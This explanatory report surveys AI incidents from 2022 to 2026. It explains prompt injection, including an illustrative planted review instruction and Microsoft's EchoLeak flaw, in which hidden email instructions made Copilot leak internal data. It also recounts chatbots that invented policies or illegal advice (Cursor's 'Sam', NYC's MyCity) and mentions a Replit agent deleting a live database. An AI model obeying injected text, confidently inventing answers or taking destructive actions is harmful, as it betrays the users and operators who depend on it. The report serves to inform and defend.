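# Hijacked AI software, misleading chatbots and AI-related security breaches, 2022 to 2026

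## What counts as an AI incident, and how the systems involved work

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone, helps a person do harm, or is found to be vulnerable to such use. These incidents became a public concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI (software that produces text, code or images from patterns learned in training) spread into customer service, offices and programming tools. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

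Three kinds of incident recur in the public record from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2026. In the first, outsiders hijack AI software and make it act against its owner or users, as when somebody planted an instruction in Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. In the second, chatbots and agents give wrong answers or act on them, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. In the third, AI is involved in a breach of a defended computer system as the tool, the target or the intruder, as when attackers used Anthropic's model Claude in an espionage campaign in September 2025.

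Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, but some incidents fit more than one category. A wrong answer about a fare is clearly a malfunction, and espionage is clearly malicious use. A hijacking involves both, because someone intends harm and a weakness in how the product works lets them cause it.

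### How a chatbot is put together

A modern chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The organisation that runs the chatbot supplies information the model doesn't have on its own, such as a particular airline's refund rules or a city's licensing law.

Suppose a public library offers a chatbot on its website, and a reader asks it whether they can renew a book that someone else has reserved. Before the model receives anything, other software searches the library's pages and picks out passages that look relevant. It combines these with the reader's question and the library's standing instructions, which might tell the chatbot to be polite, stick to library business and send complaints to the front desk. The model receives the instructions, passages and question as text, and continues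 that text with an answer. Engineers call the search step retrieval and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

Some chatbots don't search for the relevant rules because their standing instructions already contain all of them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 30 imitation company chatbots this way for testing in *Beyond Single-Policy*. The instructions for each chatbot had four blocks: its role, the complete list of company policies (about 29 rules per company), a statement that it had no tools to act with, and the kinds of response it could give, such as answering, withholding, asking for verification or passing the customer on.

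### Why the answer can be wrong when the document is right

Language models produce false statements, usually called hallucinations, in the same fluent prose as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student guessing on a hard exam. Training and testing mostly reward guessing over admitting ignorance, so models learn to guess.

Developers introduced retrieval partly to fix this problem. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that retrieval makes invented details less frequent but does not eliminate them. Most of an answer will be correct, but it may include a date, figure or causal link that is not in the source document, and nothing in the writing distinguishes it from the rest.

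This can happen in several ways. The search may return passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, two documents that disagree, or a text so long that the model neglects the middle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, lists all three and cites legal research tools that hallucinated at rates of up to 33%, contrary to their vendors' claims. The model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved passage. Even state-of-the-art models frequently do this when the two conflict, according to research reviewed in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026).

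The hardest case for an operator is a wrong answer after a successful search. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that models can contradict the supplied text even when it contains the relevant evidence. The problem is common enough in customer service that *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) gives it a separate category, "misuse of retrieved results", which covers replies that fail to use the right information, mismatch it or make something up instead.

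How often language models make things up depends heavily on what they are asked. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents by template from a database of made-up facts and questioned 35 downloadable models about them. Some questions concerned people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer had to be an invention. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models did so for 5 to 7%. At 128,000 tokens the best rate nearly tripled, and at 200,000 every model Roig tested was above 10%.

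These figures are shares of trap questions, not all questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to a chatbot running today. The more durable result is that finding facts and not making them up are separate abilities. In one set of runs, Qwen3 235B answered roughly 90% of all questions correctly but made up answers to more than 20% of the trap questions. GLM 4.5 Air scored only a point or two higher overall but made up answers to 3 to 6% of the trap questions. An operator who tests a chatbot only on questions that the documents answer will not notice this difference.

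Real customers also ask questions that fall under more than one rule, and chatbots handle these less well. Suppose one company policy lets a chatbot describe products and another forbids personal medical advice. A customer who asks which lunch would suit her diabetes should get the description but not the advice. When Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and the chatbots erred about three times as often on those as on the rest. The gap was wider with the imitation companies, where five models that went wrong on 2 to 4% of questions about a single rule went wrong on 16 to 49% when they had to handle the same rules together, even though their instructions contained the full text of every rule. Typically the chatbot either gave the permitted information and then added what was forbidden, or refused everything.

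The automatic judge that scored those answers missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found, so the true error rates may well be higher. Liu and colleagues also asked three working city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, 30 such questions each and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. They chose questions likely to cause problems, so this result doesn't estimate how often residents get a bad answer.

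Careful engineering can achieve much higher accuracy on a narrower task. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a company's paper about its own health-care agents, reports 99.4% accuracy in quoting policies. One check discards irrelevant passages before the model writes, and a second compares the draft with the remaining passages and forces a revision if anything lacks support. The figure is the company's own, and quoting a policy is presumably easier than applying several to a person's circumstances. Still, the result suggests that an ordinary chatbot's error rate depends partly on how much checking the operator paid for.

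### From answers to actions

An AI agent uses the same kind of model, but the surrounding software lets the model's output trigger actions. The software gives the model a list of tools, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or issuing a refund. When the model's output names a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next step. This repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The agent also needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a right to use other systems.

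If the library's chatbot misreads the rule on renewals, a reader gets bad information but may still check with the desk. If the library replaces the chatbot with an agent that can edit loan records, the same misreading cancels somebody else's reservation, whether or not anyone believes the wrong answer. *SoK* points out that errors can also build on each other, because a false statement produced at one step becomes part of the text the model works from at the next.

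*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes agent failures as failures of a whole system. The model's behaviour matters, but so do the credentials it can use, its tools, the untrusted material it reads and the authority people have delegated to it. Two agents running the same model can differ greatly in the damage they could do. When a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, for instance, the damage depended on the agent's power to delete it.

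Kumar and colleagues grade each event by how independently the system acted. An assistant responds within an interaction that a user started. An approval-gated copilot needs a person to confirm the consequential step. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such steps unprompted within a task a person gave it, and a fully autonomous agent runs without a person in the loop. The grade is based on what the system did during the event, regardless of how the product was marketed.

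### Prompt injection

An agent that reads email, web pages or shared documents is reading text that strangers wrote. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

Imagine that the library's agent compiles a weekly bulletin from readers' book reviews. One reader reviews a cookery book and adds a line asking any software that summarises the review to describe every new book as being about penguins. A librarian would ignore the line, but the agent may well follow it and send out a bulletin about penguins, even though the reader had no access to the agent and didn't break into any system. Specialists call this an indirect injection because the instruction arrives inside material the agent was supposed to process. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat.

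Software had a similar problem in the 1990s, when attackers found that they could type database commands into web forms and badly written websites would run them. The fix, which took many years to spread, was to send visitors' input to the database separately from the commands, so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a model processes all of its text in the same way to predict the next token.

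Developers wrap retrieved documents in markers, tag each stretch of text with a role such as user or tool, and warn the model not to obey anything in the documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these practices useful but says they create no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why. It measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that the style of a text outweighs its label. Text from a web page that sounds like a user's request is represented much like a real one. Before the model produced any output, the degree of this confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed.

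There is some disagreement about whether this problem is permanent. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix it. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, after an older term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. The *Lifecycle* survey treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem. Possible solutions include blocks of text that cannot trigger actions, or a separate program that decides which content may authorise what. The two positions overlap, because an outside program can block an action even if the model doesn't recognise the trick, and David C likewise advises assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and limiting what it can do when it is. He also passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule,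 the library's agent could read reviews but could not send the bulletin until somebody had looked at it.

Under that rule, an assistant loses access to private files each time it opens an outside email. This makes it much less useful, because businesses buy assistants specifically to read outside email and use private files together.

### EchoLeak: a flaw without a known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and it can draw on a user's mail and files. In June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email, it would follow the instructions, collect sensitive internal data and expose it to the attacker. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals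 broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. Kumar and colleagues point out, however, that the victim did have to be using Copilot, because it retrieved the malicious email during an interaction the user had begun.

heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* observed that Copilot's access rules limit each employee to their own data, but that this data can itself be sensitive. The attack did not need to break those rules, because Copilot was allowed to read the files on the employee's behalf and the email made it use that access for the sender's benefit. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw was that Copilot mixed trusted and untrusted data in one "thought process".

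Microsoft finished fixing the flaw about five months after Aim first reported it. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered related problems in May. Gruss considered five months very long for a flaw of this sort and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

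Microsoft said it fixed the flaw before any customer was harmed, and no documented case contradicts this. The evidence is mostly Microsoft's own word, because outsiders have little means of checking. But the flaw's severity score of 9.3 describes what an attacker could do and is not evidence that anyone exploited it.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish a demonstrated flaw from realised harm, which they count only when a real party suffered a real consequence. By that test EchoLeak is a demonstration. The flaw was in a real product, and an academic paper about it has "real-world" exploit in its title, but the people who exploited it were researchers. Kumar and colleagues did class one 2026 demonstration as realised harm, because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

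A demonstrated flaw is still evidence about a product, and sometimes about a whole design. In 2026, a year after Microsoft closed one route to a user's data through Copilot, researchers demonstrated another, this time after the victim clicked a link. Microsoft's notice, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, and ThaiCERT, in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, found no reports of active exploitation.

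### How incidents become public

EchoLeak came to light because researchers looked for it and the vendor cooperated. Other incidents become public when a company publishes a notice about its own product, when a court or tribunal rules on a customer's claim, or when journalists test a service and publish its answers. Each route favours certain kinds of incident. Courts hear from people whose losses are worth a legal dispute. Companies that diligently publish security notices look worse than those that publish none, and few people report attacks that a safeguard stopped.

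Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database gathers public reports of harm from deployed AI so that developers can learn from earlier failures, and it groups reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups related news stories. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could have led to harm, and records the type and severity of harm, who was affected and where. Neither collection consistently requires the details that matter most for agents, such as which tools the agent could use, how the triggering text reached it and whether a safeguard worked.

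The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026 with 487 records, exists to fill that gap. Each record needs a source the compilers could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. The quotation shows that somebody made the claim, but the compilers did not reproduce the events. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see such incidents. They also searched in English, so failures reported only in other languages are probably missing. Given these limits, they warn against using the registry to measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many agents were running or how many failures went unpublished.

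## Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare, 2022 to 2024

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot came out of a dispute over less than 900 Canadian dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's support chatbot about the airline's discount for people who travel because a close relative has died.

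Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), reproduces part of it. According to the answer, customers who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the same website titled "Bereavement travel". The policy on that page did not cover requests made after the trip was over.

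Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the bereavement fare was roughly $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether a customer could apply afterwards. Moffatt then bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. On 17 November, the day before the flight home, Moffatt applied for the discount.

Air Canada refused to refund the difference. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent in the screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, but Moffatt did not accept it and took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia.

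### How the tribunal reasoned

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on paper without a hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate, that it made the statement without taking reasonable care that it was accurate, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss.

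The first two points were easy to establish. Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and one of its employees had more or less conceded that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

The finding of negligence is less well supported. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but the airline gave him no evidence about how the chatbot was built, tested or updated. It argued only that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a technology lawyer's commentary, suggests that the airline could have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the chatbot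 and arguing that the answer, though wrong, was not negligent.

Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate. On loss, he accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare for a last-minute flight, given that Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and then sought the refund as the chatbot described.

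Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason for this position. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". This is the airline's most famous defence, but it appears in the decision only as Rivers's paraphrase, and the airline may never have used those words. Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of a website for which the airline was responsible.

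Air Canada's remaining defences mostly failed for lack of evidence. The airline said that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, but Moffatt had followed the one the chatbot gave. It also relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, without supplying the relevant text. It denied all of Moffatt's allegations but did not say what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the phone call. Rivers also refused to deduct the $200 coupon, because Moffatt had never accepted it.

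Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. Moffatt should probably have received $20 more, because the decision contains two $10 errors. It gives the combined price of the two tickets as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and it overstates by $10 what the outbound flight would have cost at the reduced rate.

*Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot* reports that the airline told its author, Ashley Belanger, that it would comply with the ruling and considered the matter closed. Belanger found no chatbot on the airline's website shortly after the ruling, but the airline did not confirm that it had withdrawn the tool.

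### The chatbot probably did not use a language model

The decision does not establish what kind of software answered Moffatt, and Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many accounts nevertheless present the case as an AI hallucination. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still did so in July 2026, under a heading about companies' liability for hallucinations.

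Air Canada developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to an airline spokesperson quoted in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*. Lawyers at McMillan had already suggested in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have matched keywords in a customer's question to prewritten replies, in which case an inaccurate or outdated script could have caused the error.

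However, Belanger notes that in March 2023 the airline's chief information officer, Mel Crocker, described the chatbot as an AI "experiment". This is compatible with the spokesperson's statement, because companies also used the term "AI" for older software that sorts customers' questions and selects a prepared reply. Some doubt remains, because the spokesperson's statement came after the ruling and nobody tested it in the proceedings, but the case is still poor evidence about hallucination.

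If a person wrote the chatbot's bad reply, the operator can correct it once for every later customer. A language model may get the same rule right for one customer and wrong for the next.

The case is good evidence that a company can publish two contradictory rules and leave a customer to pay for the mistake. It does not show what would have happened if Air Canada had tested its chatbot carefully or warned customers about errors. Sookman points out that the airline did not appear to rely on any disclaimer, so Rivers did not have to decide whether warnings like those New York City later put on its business chatbot would protect an operator. Experts cited by Belanger thought a warning might have spared the airline liability. McMillan's lawyers recommend disclaimers but caution that they may not fully protect a company.

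### Cursor's invented login policy

Cursor's support bot is a comparable case in which generative AI certainly wrote the answer. Cursor, made by the start-up Anysphere, is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In April 2025, some of its users were logged out whenever they switched devices. Those who asked customer support received an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that no such policy existed and that "Sam" was an AI bot.

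The company confirmed both points. After a user's account spread on Hacker News and Reddit, co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit that Cursor had no such policy and that customers were free to use it on several machines. He blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and apologised. According to eWeek, he later attributed the logouts to a security update. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, an aggregator's summary, adds that Cursor fixed the bug, announced refunds for affected users and started labelling AI-generated support replies. The evidence for these later steps is weaker than for Truell's posts. The company did not respond to Goldman's request for comment.

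It is harder to say how much harm the bot did. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records these reports without a number. The cancellations can't have hurt the company much. It was reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion at the time of the incident, and in December 2025 *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) described it as a $29 billion start-up. The article also reported Truell's statement that AI now handled 80% of support tickets from Cursor's own employees, so the company was still using automated support, at least internally.

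Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's written rule, whereas Cursor had no rule at all. Cursor's support did not yet know why the logouts were happening, but the bot gave customers a plausible explanation instead of saying so. Roig's trap questions measured this kind of error.

Cursor's customers also had less reason to be suspicious, because the email was signed with a person's name, "Sam". Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. A label would have given them a reason to doubt the reply.

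### The weight of the ruling and what came after

*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The Canadian law firm Lerners notes that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and it isn't a court, according to the American Bar Association's Business Law Today. Courts don't have to follow the decision. Five days after the ruling, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, in a message to fellow academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024). Air Canada's poor defence weakens the precedent further, because Rivers could only reject the arguments the airline made.

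The principle behind *Moffatt* is much older and better supported. Sookman cites a 1972 ruling in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, and a Canadian judgment that a business does not avoid liability by automating its actions. *Moffatt* applied this principle to a chatbot, and its story was easy to retell, which may explain why the case's influence exceeds its legal force. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still used the case as its starting point for discussing South African companies.

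A more senior court has since reached a similar result in a case about a chatbot that did use AI. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. In April 2025 the company's chatbot said, in answer to a question, that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and the chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. Nobody disputed that the company's web pages were correct on this point. The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on those pages and the company's FAQs.

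Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's own conduct. The court disagreed, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could control how it answered. The company had stopped the false answers after the association complained, using a new instruction and a word filter. The court held that the company could reasonably have done this before launch, since patients were obviously likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications.

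The company also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and check its answers. This raises a question similar to the one about warnings that *Moffatt* left open. The court found no basis for assuming such general distrust and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that a company expecting its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed one. The court did not decide whether the result would change if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

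The two rulings apply different law. The German case concerned unfair competition, and no customer had to prove a loss for the court to order the company to stop making the claims. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the rulings as consistent and identifies a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. That may be premature, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026.

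Other German courts have held AI companies responsible for false statements about third parties. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) summarises a Hamburg ruling on the chatbot Grok's false claim that an association received government funding. These cases support the general principle that operators are responsible for their systems' output, but they don't involve customers who relied on that output.

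A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. In June 2025 a user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got details of a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reported, and the court dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status of its own and so cannot make binding declarations, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make any on the company's behalf.

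Rivers and the Hangzhou court therefore agreed that a chatbot is not a legal person. In Canada this left the airline responsible for a careless statement about its own fares, while in Hangzhou it meant that nobody with legal authority had made the promise. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service and hold the provider liable only if it was at fault, not for an error alone. Clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards have helped providers win. The Hangzhou judgment is final, but it concerned a general-purpose chatbot's answer about a university that the provider did not run. A Chinese court might well be stricter with an airline whose chatbot misstated its own refund rules.

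American courts had apparently not decided a comparable case by June 2026, according to DLA Piper. A 2025 California law, however, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame.

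## New York City's business chatbot, 2023 to 2026

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 and kept it online for more than two years, although journalists found within months that it was advising people to break the law. The chatbot certainly used a language model, whereas Air Canada's may not have. It answered questions about the law, so its mistakes could hurt tenants and workers who had never used it.

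The chatbot was part of MyCity, Mayor Eric Adams's project to bring the city's online services together. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (16 October 2023), the Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 pages of the city's business website, including advice on following regulations and avoiding fines. It called the chatbot a pilot and acknowledged that AI can produce inaccurate results. The announcement also said the city would develop a framework for evaluating the risks of AI tools, so the chatbot went public before that framework existed.

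City staff and outside contractors built the chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI service. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, later told a City Council hearing that the first version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was already an older model (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024).

### The Markup's test

In early 2024 reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, restaurant owner or shopkeeper might ask. They published the results on 29 March with two local newsrooms, The City and Documented. According to *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024), the chatbot said that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take workers' tips and restaurants could refuse cash. It also said that no rules required employers to tell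 staff about schedule changes, and suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices. All of this was wrong, and the chatbot made similar mistakes in other languages.

The chatbot sometimes answered the same question differently, so the reporters repeated their question about vouchers. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept them, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to.

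The Markup checked the answers against laws and rules such as a 2020 city law on cash payments and a federal ban on hiding funeral prices. It also showed its findings to Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, which gives free legal help. Black then tried the chatbot herself and found more errors. It told her that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on residential rents. In fact, landlords cannot lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and rents are limited in the city's many rent-stabilised apartments.

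The test showed that the chatbot gave seriously wrong answers to ordinary questions, but not how often, because The Markup did not publish how many questions it asked or how many the chatbot answered correctly.

### Vouchers, cash and tips

Section 8 vouchers are federal subsidies that help people on low incomes pay rent. Quartz pointed out that, according to the city's website, landlords have been forbidden since 2008 to discriminate by lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance. The main exception is for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot answered correctly when Quartz asked about rental assistance. The city may have corrected it by then, or Quartz may have happened to get a right answer where The Markup's ten staff members got wrong ones.

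The chatbot said that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. Stores have had to accept it since November 2020, under a law meant to protect people without bank accounts. The law was almost three years old when the chatbot launched, so a recent change in the rules cannot explain the error. A recent change might explain why the chatbot still gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour in April 2024, since the rate had risen from $15 to $16 that year.

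The chatbot cited a genuine source for its wrong answer about tips, which Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces in full. Asked whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips, the chatbot said yes and referred to the city's page on payroll and tip reporting. It explained that workers who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and that the employer must report them too. From this it concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips".

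The reporting rule exists, but having to report money does not give anyone the right to keep it. New York's Labor Law forbids employers to demand or accept any part of a worker's tips, although they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. The page was on the right topic but did not say who may keep the tips, which is one way retrieval can fail. The model then made a bad inference about the missing information. An employer who followed the link would have found the reporting rule as the chatbot had described it, and nothing that contradicted the chatbot's conclusion.

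Allen (2024) reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* that neither Microsoft nor City Hall would tell Reuters what was causing the errors. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a similar chatbot as a demonstration, and it correctly answered questions about landlords' duties. In an interview republished by Nieman Lab, he said the city's version was "almost never right" and doubted that its documents had been loaded at all. This is probably too harsh, since its answer about tips accurately described a city page and other people who tried the chatbot got some correct answers. Soma also said it is easy to make such a chatbot right most of the time but almost impossible to make it right every time.

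### The argument over testing in public

Adams refused to take the chatbot down. "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," he told reporters on 2 April 2024, adding that any technology has to go into a real environment "to iron out the kinks". His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which made mistakes early on and then improved. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation said it expected to reduce inaccurate answers significantly as soon as the following week.

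Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible". She told the Associated Press that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Jevin West of the University of Washington added that people trust governments more than they trust companies, so officials need to consider what happens to someone who follows bad advice. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had made a similar point at a panel in March. While praising the city's chatbot, he alluded to Air Canada's and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

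The city replied that it had always described the chatbot as a pilot and disclosed the risks, and that it had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers through the chatbot. Adams said only fearful people would abandon a technology because it was not yet working as they wanted.

Adams was right that real users expose faults that developers miss. But city staff could easily have predicted questions about tips, vouchers and the minimum wage and asked them before the launch. The Hamm court later reasoned similarly about the cosmetic clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications for its doctors.

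It is unclear how well the city tested the chatbot. Fraser told the council in September 2024 that the city had done a "substantial amount" of in-house testing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). The city had also let members of the public try the chatbot and say how they felt about it, but this kind of test is unlikely to catch a wrong answer that sounds helpful. A month later, a council member asked another technology official, Alex Foard, about testing, and he said he would have to check with colleagues. The city eventually gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the auditors found the summary too vague to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

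### Disclaimers as a remedy

The city's quickest response was to strengthen the warnings on the chatbot's page. The page originally said that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content", but also that it was trained to provide official information. Within days of the investigation, the page described the chatbot as a beta product, still being tested. It told people to double-check answers through the links provided or on the MyCity Business site, and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice.

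The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and the answer was yes. The warning was on the web page, but the model apparently either had not received it or did not follow it.

Users who are warned only that some answers are wrong can't tell which ones, so a careful user has to check everything. Andrew Rigie, head of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, which represents restaurants and bars, told Allen that having to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct "defeats the purpose". Brennan (2024), in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*, made a similar objection to the council on behalf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Checking was also harder than the warning implied, because the chatbot often gave no links.

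A disclaimer may limit an operator's legal liability, but only the person using the chatbot sees it. A waiter whose employer kept the tips, or a tenant turned away because of a housing voucher, would not have seen it.

### Corrections and refusals

On the Friday after Adams's press conference, Entrepreneur found that the chatbot had stopped making some of the errors The Markup had reported, but still gave wrong answers about cash and the minimum wage. Two days earlier, it had told the Associated Press that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It had also said that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and told the customers.

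The city replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the summer of 2024 and made the chatbot decline questions outside its scope. At the September hearing, council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had received inaccurate information about permits and starting a business as recently as the previous week. Fraser answered that staff had looked up every time users had asked the questions in the press reports, and that wrong answers beyond the reported ones were rare. He gave no figures. In October Foard said there were fewer errors but could not say how many fewer, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024).

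In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot's subject matter again, adding material from 311, the city's service for general questions and complaints. The fullest account of how the chatbot performed after that is the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December by the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog.

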